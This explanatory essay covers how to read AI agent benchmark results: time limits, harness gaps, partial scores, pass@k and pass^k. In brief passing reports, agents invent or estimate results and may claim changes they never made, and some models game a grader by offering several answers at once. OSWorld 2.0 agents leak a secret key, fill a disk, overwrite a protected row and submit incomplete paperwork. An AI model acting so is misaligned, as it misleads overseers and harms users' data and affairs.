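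An evaluator who suspects that the time limit caused a zero should extend the run instead of repeating it. On 17 EdgeBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in a continuous 12-hour run. The best of six separate two-hour runs scored only 36.1, because each had to start from scratch.

Results under different time limits aren't comparable. On EdgeBench, GPT-5.5 scores higher with four hours than Claude Opus 4.8 does with two, although Opus scores higher whenever both have the same time. Terminal-Bench (2025) removed a score from its leaderboard because the submission had changed the time limits.

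When a task has a limit in minutes, a model can also fail because its servers respond slowly. Harbor-Index first gave the Claude, Gemini and GPT models 24 hours per task. It then set each limit at roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's time, or at three hours if every model failed. Under these limits, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro timed out on about 11% of tasks, and the open-weight models on 31% to 46%. Terminal-Bench explains that the open-weight models took more time per step but no more steps. The same models might pass some of the tasks they failed if they ran on faster hardware.

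### Missing tools and missing vision

A model may score zero because its harness lacks something the task requires. Terminus-2, the common harness in the Harbor-Index evaluation, has only a text terminal and can't show images to a model, while the other harnesses can. Terminal-Bench looked at tasks that a model had passed in one harness but not the other. Where the task depended on reading a figure, a photo or a game board, the model passed only in the harness with vision 12 times and only in Terminus-2 once. On all other tasks the two harnesses were about even, at 37 and 39. A capable model could easily score zero on a tier of image tasks in Terminus-2, and the score alone wouldn't reveal that the harness was the cause.

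A harness can also lower a model's pass rate in less obvious ways. Terminus-2 requires the model to write every action in a strict text format. It rejected badly formatted actions in 7.3% of the runs by open-weight models, and each rejection used up a step. This probably matters less than the lack of vision, but it mostly affects weaker models.

Agents don't always use the tools they are given. Every mainstream agent in Agents' Last Exam had 14 tools for controlling the desktop, including ones for clicking, typing and taking screenshots. Although 34% of the public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, the desktop tools made up only a small share of the agents' actions in most configurations. Agents usually tried to do the work with scripts. This sometimes succeeds, as when agents skipped the 3D brain viewer, but it fails if the program stores its results where a script can't reach them.

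But trouble with graphical software can't explain all the zeros on Last-Exam, because agents also passed none of its 20 Linux tasks, which can be done entirely from the command line.

The clearest way to test whether the harness is causing a zero is to change only the harness and keep the model and tasks the same. An evaluator can also list what each task requires, such as vision, internet access or a particular program, and confirm that the harness provides it. Running the reference solution isn't enough to confirm this, because the solution is usually a script that already contains the answer, so it can pass even if the harness gives the agent no way to view an image the task depends on.

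### Missing knowledge

An agent with working tools and enough time may still not know how the job is done. Sun and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens by classifying the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. One model wrote a report on each failed run, and another, GPT-4o, assigned the report to a category. The appendix gives these shares, leaving out timeouts:

| Group | Share | Breakdown |
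|---|---|---|
| Approach | 47% | Wrong strategy 30%, stopped early or left work out 17% |
| Understanding | 31% | Lack of domain knowledge 25%, invented data or results 6% |
| Execution | 22% | Wrong output format 10%, bugs 8%, trouble with graphical software 4% |

Sun and colleagues write in their main text that understanding and approach errors together make up about three quarters of failures, which agrees with the 78% in the appendix. They conclude that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge, but the appendix doesn't support that. It defines approach errors as cases in which the agent understood the field but chose the wrong plan. Lack of domain knowledge accounts for only a quarter of failures, a smaller share than approach errors. Even that quarter is generous, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose this category whenever an expert would have avoided the mistake.

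According to the appendix, most of these failures came from misunderstanding or poor planning, and only about a fifth from faulty execution of a sound plan. But this breakdown covers a single agent and combines failures from all three tiers, so the mix on Last-Exam could differ.

The categories are also hard to tell apart. In the mold-flow task, the agent submitted estimates in place of some of the simulation results. It may not have known where Moldex3D keeps the results, it may have given up looking, or it may have invented the numbers. Each explanation belongs in a different category, and the same record of the run could fit all three. Terminal-Bench's researchers tried two sets of fixed categories for Harbor-Index and abandoned both, partly because a run's record rarely shows whether the model lacked knowledge or reasoned badly.

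A better way to test whether missing knowledge caused a failure is to supply it and run the agent again. In what Lue Chee Lip and colleagues call a hint ladder, the evaluator keeps the model, harness, tools and time limit the same and adds information in steps chosen in advance. If a small hint turns failure into success, the agent probably lacked that piece of information. If the agent needs a lot of guidance, its difficulty goes beyond one missing piece of information. Both they and Terminal-Bench propose such experiments but have not yet run them.

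The agent might pass by luck, so it needs several runs both with and without the hint. If it passes none of ten runs without the hint and six of ten with it, the hint almost certainly helped. The agent's true pass rate without the hint could be as high as 26%, but even at that rate it would pass six or more of ten runs only about 2% of the time. The hint should not give away the answer, because then a pass would show only that the agent can copy it.

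### Where to start with a zero

The order of the checks matters because if a task is broken, every later test on it is worthless. It also makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort.

1. Calculate the upper bound from the number of tasks. If the bound is too high to be useful, add tasks or runs before drawing conclusions about the agent.
2. Submit the reference solution to the same grader, on the same machine and under the same limits as the agent, and do it more than once. Submit an empty answer too, which should fail. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) recommends a similar minimum standard: a known correct solution should run reliably within the benchmark's budget. This can reveal a limit that is far too short, but a script that already contains the answer needs less time than an agent that has to find it.
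3. Sort the failed runs by how they ended. Set aside runs that crashed before the agent did any real work. If many timed out, extend a sample of them and see whether any pass.
4. Compare the tools the tasks need with the tools the harness provides, and try a different harness with the same model.
5. Read the remaining failures, starting with the near misses, and find the check that each one failed. A gate or an unstated requirement may have rejected usable work. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) lists two warning signs of an unfair task: different agents arrive at the same wrong answer, or the pass rate swings widely after a tiny change, such as a new package version.
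6. Give the agent hints on the tasks that are left. If it still fails with the relevant knowledge in hand, the likely causes are the difficulty of individual steps and the accumulation of errors over many of them. Running the same steps as separate short tasks helps to distinguish the two.

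## What partial scores show and what they conceal

Some agents that pass no tasks still get much further than others, and partial scores show the difference. But a partial score measures how much of the grader's checklist the work satisfies, which can be a poor guide to how much of the job remains or whether the result is usable.

### Separating agents that rarely pass

The October 2026 version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* reports 782 runs, one for each of 17 models on each of 46 tasks. At a pass threshold of 1.0, ten of the models passed no tasks and tied for last place. At 0.95, only Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 still passed none, with mean partial scores of 0.25 and 0.10 respectively. Kimi K2.6 came close to passing several times, with a best score of 0.94.

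The benchmark's designers call a run a near miss if it scores at least 0.75 but less than 0.95. Near misses were almost twice as common as full passes:

| Score | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |
| 0.05 to below 0.75 | 401 | 51.3% |
| 0.75 to below 0.95 (near miss) | 90 | 11.5% |
| 0.95 or higher (full pass) | 50 | 6.4% |

The pass rate treats all 732 runs below 0.95 as the same failure, although 241 of them achieved almost nothing and 90 came close.

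Partial scores distinguish between weak agents better than pass rates do because they also count progress on failed tasks. An agent with a true pass rate of 2% would pass about one of 46 tasks. Doubling that rate would add only about one more pass, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Small gaps in partial scores can also be due to chance. Four models passed exactly one task at the 0.95 threshold, and their mean partial scores ranged from 0.27 for GPT-5.4 to 0.32 for GLM 5.2. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.3, the standard error of their mean is 0.3/√46, or about 0.044. That is nearly the size of the range, so these four models are still practically tied. The gap of 0.15 between Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 is harder to explain by chance.

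Pass rates and mean partial scores rank the 17 models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The correlation is below 1 partly because the pass rate can't order models that passed the same number of tasks.

Partial scores can also show roughly how far failed runs get. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 20 programming tasks that take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. The best pass rate was 16.7%. The abstract reports that most tasks stall at less than 30% completion, but in the detailed results the share of runs below 30% averaged 50%, ranging from 38% to 65% depending on the agent.

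Feng and colleagues conclude that the critical failures often happen early. This is plausible because later steps in many of the tasks depend on earlier ones. However, the score is the share of steps that pass their tests at the end, so it doesn't record when the agent went wrong. An agent that built most of a program and then broke something that nearly every test needs would also score low.

### OSWorld 2.0 at its launch and since

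OSWorld 2.0 has 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. At its launch in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them and had a mean partial score of 54.8%. Scores have risen considerably since then. Steel.dev, which tracks published benchmark results, lists both figures for several newer agents. The first three rows of the table below are launch results from *OSWorld 2.0*, and the rest are from Steel.dev. The last column is the average score on the tasks that the agent didn't complete, calculated from its completion rate and mean partial score.

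| Agent | Tasks completed | Mean partial score | Average on uncompleted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |

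These rows are not all comparable, because the tasks and grading changed between releases, and Anthropic modified both for its Fable 5.1 run. The evaluator's choices can affect the results as much as the model does. Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the tasks when Snorkel AI ran it, but Anthropic's own figures, as quoted by the software company Vellum, are 39.6% completed and a partial score of 75.4%. Some developers use only the 82 tasks that work offline. In the run by Zhu and colleagues, one of those 82 failed during set-up and counted as zero, which alone lowered the highest possible result to 98.8%.

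Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for a model from November 2026, lists the highest recent partial score, 89.3% on the offline tasks of a later release, OSWorld 2.1. Its comparison table gives only partial scores for this benchmark, not completion rates.

The two measures often rise together, but not always. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. When Opus 4.7 could make several tool calls in one step, its completion rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its partial score stayed at about 49%. Steel.dev lists a partial score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 of 33.9% with medium thinking and 41.5% with maximum thinking, but the share of completed tasks fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

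*OSWorld 2.0* summarizes its results on cost as "Extra inference buys partial credit, not completion", which is true of GPT-5.5 but not of Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. With 500 steps, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% and had a partial score of 49.1%. In a cheaper run with a smaller step budget, listed on Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* leaderboard for the benchmark, it completed 4.6% and scored 20.3%.

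Publishers disagree about which measure to put first. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because partial scores distinguish between agents better. The research group Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed and keeps the partial scores in its downloadable data. Partial scores make sense for comparing agents, and the share of tasks completed makes sense for readers who want to know how often the work gets done.

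### Whether sudden gains are real

Partial scores can also show progress before the pass rate does. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes a related argument about language models. Researchers had called some abilities emergent because small models scored near zero on tests of them and scores climbed steeply once models passed a certain size. The paper argues that much of this suddenness came from all-or-nothing scoring.

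The argument uses the same multiplication as the p^n model of long tasks. If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability q, the mean partial score is q, but the pass rate is q^10 because passing requires all ten. The last column of the table shows how many passes to expect on a tier of 38 tasks.

| Mean partial score (q) | Pass rate (q^10) | Expected passes in 38 tasks |
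|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 1.1 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 4.1 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 13.3 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 22.8 |

Raising an agent's success rate on each requirement from 50% to 70% adds about one expected pass, so an evaluator who looked only at the pass rate would probably miss the improvement. Raising it from 70% to 90% adds about 12 and looks like a breakthrough, even though the gain on each requirement is the same.

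Schaeffer and his coauthors tested this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted the wrong symbols in each answer instead of requiring the exact answer, the curves became much smoother. With larger test sets, they also found that the smaller models were sometimes right, at rates too low for the original tests to detect. In a review of a large collection of benchmarks, they found that more than nine in ten of the claimed emergent abilities occurred under two metrics, one of which required an exact match.

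Jason Wei, who had helped to popularize the idea of emergent abilities, replied in a 2023 blog post that an exact match is often what people need. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Giving 37 partial credit because it is closer than a wild guess is arbitrary and doesn't help that person. The same objection applies to long tasks with one essential result, such as the closing balance in a set of accounts.

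In another reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their error in predicting text during training rather than by their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until this error fell below a certain value, and then it improved. The same happened with continuous metrics, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the only cause of sudden gains.

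These positions are more compatible than they may seem, because a jump in the pass rate can follow from steady improvement and still matter a lot in practice. In the table, an agent that improves from 80% to 95% on each requirement goes from about 4 finished tasks to about 23. Partial scores help explain that jump, but someone who needs finished work gets most of the benefit while the jump is happening.

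Results on real benchmarks also differ greatly from this simple model. Opus 4.8 completed about one in five OSWorld 2.0 tasks. With an independent 54.8% chance of satisfying each of the roughly 27 checkpoints in a task, it would have completed fewer than one in ten million. It must therefore have satisfied nearly every checkpoint on some tasks and few on others. As a result, the pass rate may rise earlier and more gently than the table suggests, and nobody can calculate it from the partial score alone.

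### Whether partial scores predict later passes

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* presents near misses as a likely early sign of progress, which would raise partial scores before it raised pass rates. This is a prediction about later models, and the paper doesn't test it. Feng and colleagues also don't check whether later models complete the tasks their agents left unfinished.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* includes older and newer models from the same companies, which gives some evidence on whether partial scores predict later passes. Kimi K2.6 had five near misses and no full passes at the 0.95 threshold, and the later Kimi K2.7 Code passed three tasks, as one would expect if near misses come before passes. But Grok 4.20 had the lowest mean partial score of all 17 models, and the later Grok 4.5 had both the highest partial score, 0.51, and the highest pass rate, 28.3%. Someone using partial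 scores to predict which company would next do well on this benchmark would have ranked xAI, which makes Grok, last.

Two pairs of models are too few to show whether partial scores predict which tasks later models will pass. A proper test would take the tasks one model failed, rank them by its average partial score over several runs, and check whether a later model passes the high-scoring tasks more often than the low-scoring ones. Both models would need the same tasks and graders. Partial scores would also have to predict those passes better than a simpler measure, such as how long each task takes a person.

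Some near misses may not become passes with the next model, because the missing part may be the hardest. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, seven models stopped work on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They may all have overlooked the same difficult point, which the next model could easily overlook too, or the instructions may have left out something the grader checked. Other near misses may be correct work that the grader wrongly failed. A later model would pass those tasks only if someone fixed the grader or the model happened to satisfy it.

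### What an average of 54.8% means

Readers can easily mistake a partial score for a success rate. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported that Sai, an agent from Simular, had a "73% success rate" and could therefore handle about three quarters of the tasks without human help. The 73% was Sai's mean partial score. According to Steel.dev, Sai completed 28.25% of the tasks, so a customer who gave it 100 such tasks should have expected it to finish about 28, not 73.

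A mean partial score sets only loose limits on the pass rate. If the mean is m and a full pass requires a score of 1, then

0 ≤ pass rate ≤ m

The pass rate equals the mean partial score if every run scores either 0 or 1, and it is zero if every run fails at least one check. A mean of 54.8% is therefore compatible with any pass rate from zero to 54.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2's mean of 89.3% with any from zero to 89.3%.

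Completed tasks account for 20.6 points of Opus 4.8's 54.8% score, and it earned an average of 43% of the credit on the other tasks. The score therefore also doesn't show that Opus 4.8 did about half the work.

Even that 43% measures checkpoints rather than work, and one checkpoint may take a minute to satisfy while another takes an hour. The average also gives every task equal weight, however long it takes. If an agent completes a 30-minute task and scores 0.1 on a three-hour task, its mean partial score is 55%. If the 0.1 represents 18 minutes of useful work, the agent has done 48 minutes of work out of 210, or 23%.

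The tasks that agents complete on OSWorld 2.0 are mostly the shorter ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed a task longer than 163 minutes, although partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks. The completed tasks therefore probably make up a smaller share of the benchmark's working hours than of its tasks.

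The partial score also depends on what the checkpoints examine. OSWorld 2.0 gives no credit for the route the agent took. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) instead divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals that an agent should reach along the way. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on these, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld, which checks only the final result. The partial score was lower than the success rate, which can't happen when both use the same final checks. One possible reason is that agents sometimes reach the right result while skipping subgoals.

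### Two agents with the same average

Suppose ten tasks would each take a person two hours. One agent finishes five of them and produces nothing for the other five. A second agent does half of every task. Both have a mean partial score of 50%, but the first agent's pass rate is 50% and the second's is zero.

With the agent that finishes five tasks, a person has to do the other five, which takes 10 hours. Checking the finished ones at 30 minutes each brings the total to 12.5 hours. With the agent that half-finishes all ten, an hour of work remains on each task, which is also 10 hours. But the person must also read each draft to see what has been done and whether it is right. At 30 minutes per draft, the total is 15 hours. If five of the drafts are unusable, the person has to start those tasks again, and the total rises to 20 hours, the same as without the agent.

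The half-finishing agent would be the better choice if its drafts took almost no time to check and the other agent's results were hard to verify. The 50% average doesn't measure how hard either agent's work is to check.

Real agents differ in the same way, though less sharply. *OSWorld 2.0* analyzes one run per model and finds that GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 31%. Both had mean partial scores of about 49% at launch. GPT-5.5 therefore earned credit on more tasks, while Opus 4.7 averaged a higher score on the tasks where it earned any.

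An agent can also score zero after a long attempt. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a model trained to operate computers, reports that the model wrote an average of about 245,000 tokens per task on OSWorld 2.0. The average was only about 161,000 on tasks where it scored above zero, so it used more tokens, on average, on the tasks where it scored zero.

### Outscoring a human and failing

A high score can hide a failure even when the agent has finished its work. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 48 tasks, nearly all from published computer science research. They took the code that accompanied a paper, deleted the code for its main contribution, which serves as the human reference, and asked agents to write a replacement that beats it. Agents have five hours, during which they can submit attempts for a score on a set of development tests. The final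 submission goes through further tests that the agent never sees.

A run passes only if it meets the required standard on every metric and every one of these tests. In a task about speeding up video generation, for example, the agent's code must take at most 96% of the reference's time, and three measures of picture quality must stay within small margins of the reference's values. Each run also gets a final score from 0 to 100, which combines the metrics using a formula specific to the task.

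Mang and colleagues found that most runs with a higher final score than the human reference still failed at least one requirement. The formula for another task, in which the agent compresses the memory that a language model keeps of an article, shows how this can happen. The score for each article is

100 × (share of questions answered correctly) × (0.75 + 0.25e)

where e depends on speed. It is 0.5 if the agent's code is as fast as the reference and about 0.67 if it is ten times as fast. Suppose the reference answers 80% of the questions correctly. Its score is 80 × 0.875, or 70.0. If the agent's version is ten times as fast, uses the same amount of memory and answers 77% correctly, its score is 77 × 0.917, or about 70.6. The agent outscores the reference while giving more wrong answers, and it would fail any requirement to match the reference's accuracy.

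Conversely, some runs passed with a final score equal to or below the reference's, because they met every requirement but didn't do especially well on what the formula rewards. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of its runs, and 16 tasks had no passing runs from any agent.

Even together, the two measures can miss what matters most in the work. In one task, a client looks up an entry in a database without revealing to the server which entry it wants. Muse Wonder 1.0 found a way to shrink every reply far more than any other passing run did. GPT-6.1 Sol saved much less but had a slightly higher final score, and both runs counted as passes. Mang and colleagues discovered Muse Wonder's better idea only by reading the code.

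### When unfinished work is useful

Unfinished work is worth having if it saves a person more time than they spend checking it. If a task takes T hours by hand, a draft removes a share u of that work, and checking the draft takes c hours, then the draft helps only when

u × T > c

A partial score doesn't measure how useful a draft is. A draft can pass 80% of the checks and still save no time if nobody can find the remaining faults, or if those faults affect everything else.

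Feng and colleagues' results show how much difference it makes when agents know what is wrong with their work. They let agents see the test results from an attempt and revise the work for up to three rounds. The table compares this with three independent attempts without feedback, where a task counts as passed if at least one attempt passed.

| Agent | One attempt, average | At least one pass in three attempts | Revision with test results |
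|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 55.0% |

Three fresh attempts helped a little, and revision with feedback helped much more. The agent must have been able to repair many of its failed attempts once it knew which tests it had failed. With only 20 tasks, the percentages are rough, but the difference between 5 tasks and 11 for Claude Opus 4.6 is large.

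The partial score changed much less than the pass rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the average share of new requirements met rose from 50.7% to 63.6%, while the pass rate more than tripled. After revision, the passing tasks account for 55 of the 63.6 points, so the other tasks averaged 19% at most. Feedback mainly helped the model finish tasks that were already fairly advanced, and many of the others remained far from done.

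People who use agents seldom have a complete set of tests for the job, so they have to find the faults themselves. In the same study, human guidance gave similar results to the tests. With up to three interventions from a person who explained the next steps but wrote no code, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 58.3% of the tasks. It requested help an average of 2.4 times per task, so the person had to stay available while it worked.

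Some unfinished work has to be redone because it is in the wrong form. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a video-editing task in which agents worked out the edit from still frames and lost the structure and timing of the timeline. In another task, GPT-5.5 replaced an animated transition in a presentation with rendered images. Such results may look right on screen, but they lack the editable parts a colleague would need to adjust them. In a design task, agents made a support bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. An engineer would have to measure every feature to find the errors, which could take longer than redrawing the bracket.

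An agent's unfinished work can leave a program worse off. The programming tasks in LongCLI-Bench include tests of features that worked before the agent started. Agents passed between 98.4% and 99.7% of these tests on average, but only 70.0% to 88.3% of runs passed all of them. In the other runs, the agent had broken something that used to work, and even one broken feature can be serious. DeepSeek-V3.1 in the OpenHands harness did best on these tests but completed the fewest new requirements. Feng and colleagues suggest that it broke less because it made fewer changes.

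*OSWorld 2.0* reports other kinds of harm. One agent successfully uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key in one of its files. Another found only 398 MB of free disk space and still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of a spreadsheet instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Agents also submitted incomplete visa paperwork when they should have asked the user for the missing financial evidence. A partly completed form can save the user some typing, but it may be difficult to withdraw once it has been sent to an official.

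A scale from 0 to 1 can't properly represent damage, because its lowest value is the score for doing nothing. An agent that makes no changes and an agent that deletes a client's records can both score zero. If the checklist doesn't cover the damage, the destructive agent can even score higher. The evaluator needs to check for and report damage separately, as *OSWorld 2.0* does for a subset of its tasks.

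### Showing the whole distribution

An evaluator can avoid many of these misreadings by publishing the distribution of scores along with the two averages. Feng and colleagues do this for the share of new requirements that each run met. The table gives their results for three agents, with 60 runs each.

| Share of new requirements met | Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
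|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 45.0% | 46.7% | 65.0% |
| 30% to below 60% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 60% to below 80% | 13.3% | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| 80% to below 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 11.7% |
| Mean | 41.8% | 42.0% | 25.3% |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have practically the same mean score. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max met every requirement in ten runs and Sonnet 4.5 did so in eight, but Sonnet 4.5 had nine nearly complete runs, compared with five for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These differences are too small to prove much, but they can help a developer decide what to work on. Sonnet 4.5's nearly complete runs might need only a better final check, while the many runs below 30% from both models need a different fix.

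Most of these two agents' runs scored well below or well above the mean of 42%, and only about one in seven scored between 30% and 60%, so the mean does not describe a typical run.

Evaluators should report exact zeros in a separate row, because a gate can reduce a run's score to zero after a lot of good work. For near misses, they should list the check that each run failed, so that readers can distinguish a missing screenshot from a wrong balance. Publishing each run's score on every task is better still, because anyone can then apply a different pass threshold, weight the tasks by how long they take a person, or check whether two agents fail the same ones.

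## Whether an agent succeeds every time

An agent that always passes the same half of its tasks and an agent that passes each task half the time both have a pass rate of about 50%. An evaluator who runs each task only once can't distinguish them, even by adding more tasks of the same kind.

Running each task eight times distinguishes agents that succeed consistently from those that succeed only sometimes. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task fully passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs do.

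| Agent | Pass rate, one run per task | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The steady agent gets the same result on every run of a task, so its three figures are the same. The erratic agent has about a 99.6% chance of passing a task at least once in eight runs (1 − 0.5^8) and about a 0.4% chance of passing it all eight times (0.5^8).

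### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and the agent passes c of the runs. To estimate either measure for a smaller number k, the evaluator imagines drawing k of the n runs at random. C(n,k) is the number of ways to do that, so

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction in the upper formula is the chance of drawing only failures, and the fraction in the lower one is the chance of drawing only passes. If an agent passes four of eight runs, there are 56 ways to draw three of the eight. Four of those draws contain only passes and four contain only failures, so pass^3 is 4/56, or 7%, and pass@3 is 1 − 4/56, or 93%. When k is 1, both measures equal c/n, the ordinary pass rate.

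The evaluator calculates these figures for each task and then averages them across tasks. Averaging the pass rates first and then raising the average to the power k gives a wrong answer whenever tasks differ in difficulty. For the steady agent, it would give a pass^8 of 0.4% instead of 50%.

The pass@k formula comes from a 2021 paper on code-writing models by Mark Chen and colleagues. It suits a programmer who can generate several programs, test them all and keep one that works. The pass^k measure comes from τ-bench (2024), in which Shunyu Yao and colleagues tested customer service agents on tasks such as refunds and flight changes. Each customer gets only one attempt, so a company needs the agent to get the same request right every time.

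Several evaluators have since adopted pass^k, using 3 to 20 runs per task. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) added pass@3 and pass^3 to its Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard for software engineering. Most of these evaluators still rank agents by average success on a single attempt.

### Twenty attempts at each business task

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks. They used ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft in which an agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a company's systems. The tasks cover retail, hotels, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm.

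In one task, a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket with the right resolution. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains that the grader compares the final records with the expected ones, because the agent may report a change it never made. The run fails if a change is missing or wrong, or if the agent altered anything it shouldn't have. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records. On 30 tasks, a model also checks the agent's final reply, for example to see whether it warns that the hotel can't guarantee the room.

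The table shows results for seven of the models. The last two columns are pass@20, the share of tasks that the agent passed in at least one of its 20 runs, and pass^20, the share that it passed in all 20.

| Model | Single attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
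| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 14.4% | 46.0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are real examples of the steady and erratic agents. Their single-attempt pass rates are within a point of each other, but GPT-6 Astra passed 231 of the 507 tasks every time, never passed 147, and had mixed results on 129. Kimi K3 had mixed results on 408. A company that uses GPT-6 Astra for requests it sees often could test which ones the agent handles and send the others to staff. It would learn much less from testing Kimi K3, because that agent can fail almost any request on the next attempt.

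Li and colleagues' published pass^20 figures are higher than those in the table for most models. They raise the agent's pass rate on each task to the twentieth power, so a task that it passed 19 times out of 20 counts as 36% of a success, while the table counts it as zero. Their figure for Claude Opus 5 matches the one in the table, however, so their figures probably understate its lead over GPT-6 Astra.

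These tasks are short, averaging about four to nine actions depending on the field, but many agents still can't repeat their successes on them.

### Three and eight attempts

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) used fewer repeats but many more combinations of model and harness. Its 100 tasks are everyday requests, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting messages, bookings and saved web pages. To pass, an agent must meet every correctness and safety criterion. A November preprint covered 53,100 runs of 12 models. The December version covers 84,600 runs of 19 models in five harnesses, with three attempts at each task at each of three reasoning-effort settings.

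Agents passed 42.9% of single attempts. They passed at least once in 59.9% of the groups of three attempts and all three times in 26.5%, so about a third of the groups had mixed results. If agents had a 42.9% chance of passing each attempt, whatever the task, they would have passed all three 8% of the time. The actual figure is higher because their successes are concentrated on tasks they can do fairly consistently.

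The harness may affect consistency as well as the pass rate. GPT-6 Astra passed 64.7% of single attempts in both Codex and Hermes, but it passed all three attempts in 54.7% of groups in Codex and 51.3% in Hermes. Claude Fable 5.2 passed more single attempts in Claude Code than in the Pi harness (63.0% vs. 61.0%) but passed all three attempts in fewer groups (44.7% vs. 48.3%). Both gaps in the three-pass rate are only about ten groups out of 300, so they could be due to chance.

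Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, ran eight models eight times on each of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, which experts estimated would take an average of 1.8 hours. The models date from early 2026 or before, but the results show all the main measures side by side:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 | Mean partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% |
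| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% | 32.9% |

The best agent succeeded in 24.0% of runs and had a mean partial score of 39.5%, but it succeeded every time on only 13.4% of the tasks. The eighth run added at most one percentage point to pass@8, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight runs, so a few more runs would probably not have revealed many more solvable tasks.

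Vidgen and colleagues write that agents keep the same order as k rises and conclude that they differ little in consistency. The order nearly holds for pass^k, although GPT-5 overtakes Gemini 3 Pro, but it doesn't hold for pass@k, where GPT-5.2 overtakes Gemini 3 Flash. Their agents still seem more alike in consistency than those on ThinkingBox. These results predate the discovery that some models on this benchmark were offering several answers at once, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is.

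### Repetition on the hardest tasks

On the hardest tasks, pass@k can reveal occasional successes that a single run per task misses. The table shows the expected results of eight runs on each of 38 tasks, the size of the Last-Exam tier, if the agent has the same chance of success on every task.

| Chance of passing each run | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|
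| 5% | 12.8 | practically 0 |
| 30% | 35.8 | practically 0 |
| 70% | 38.0 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 38.0 | 16.4 |

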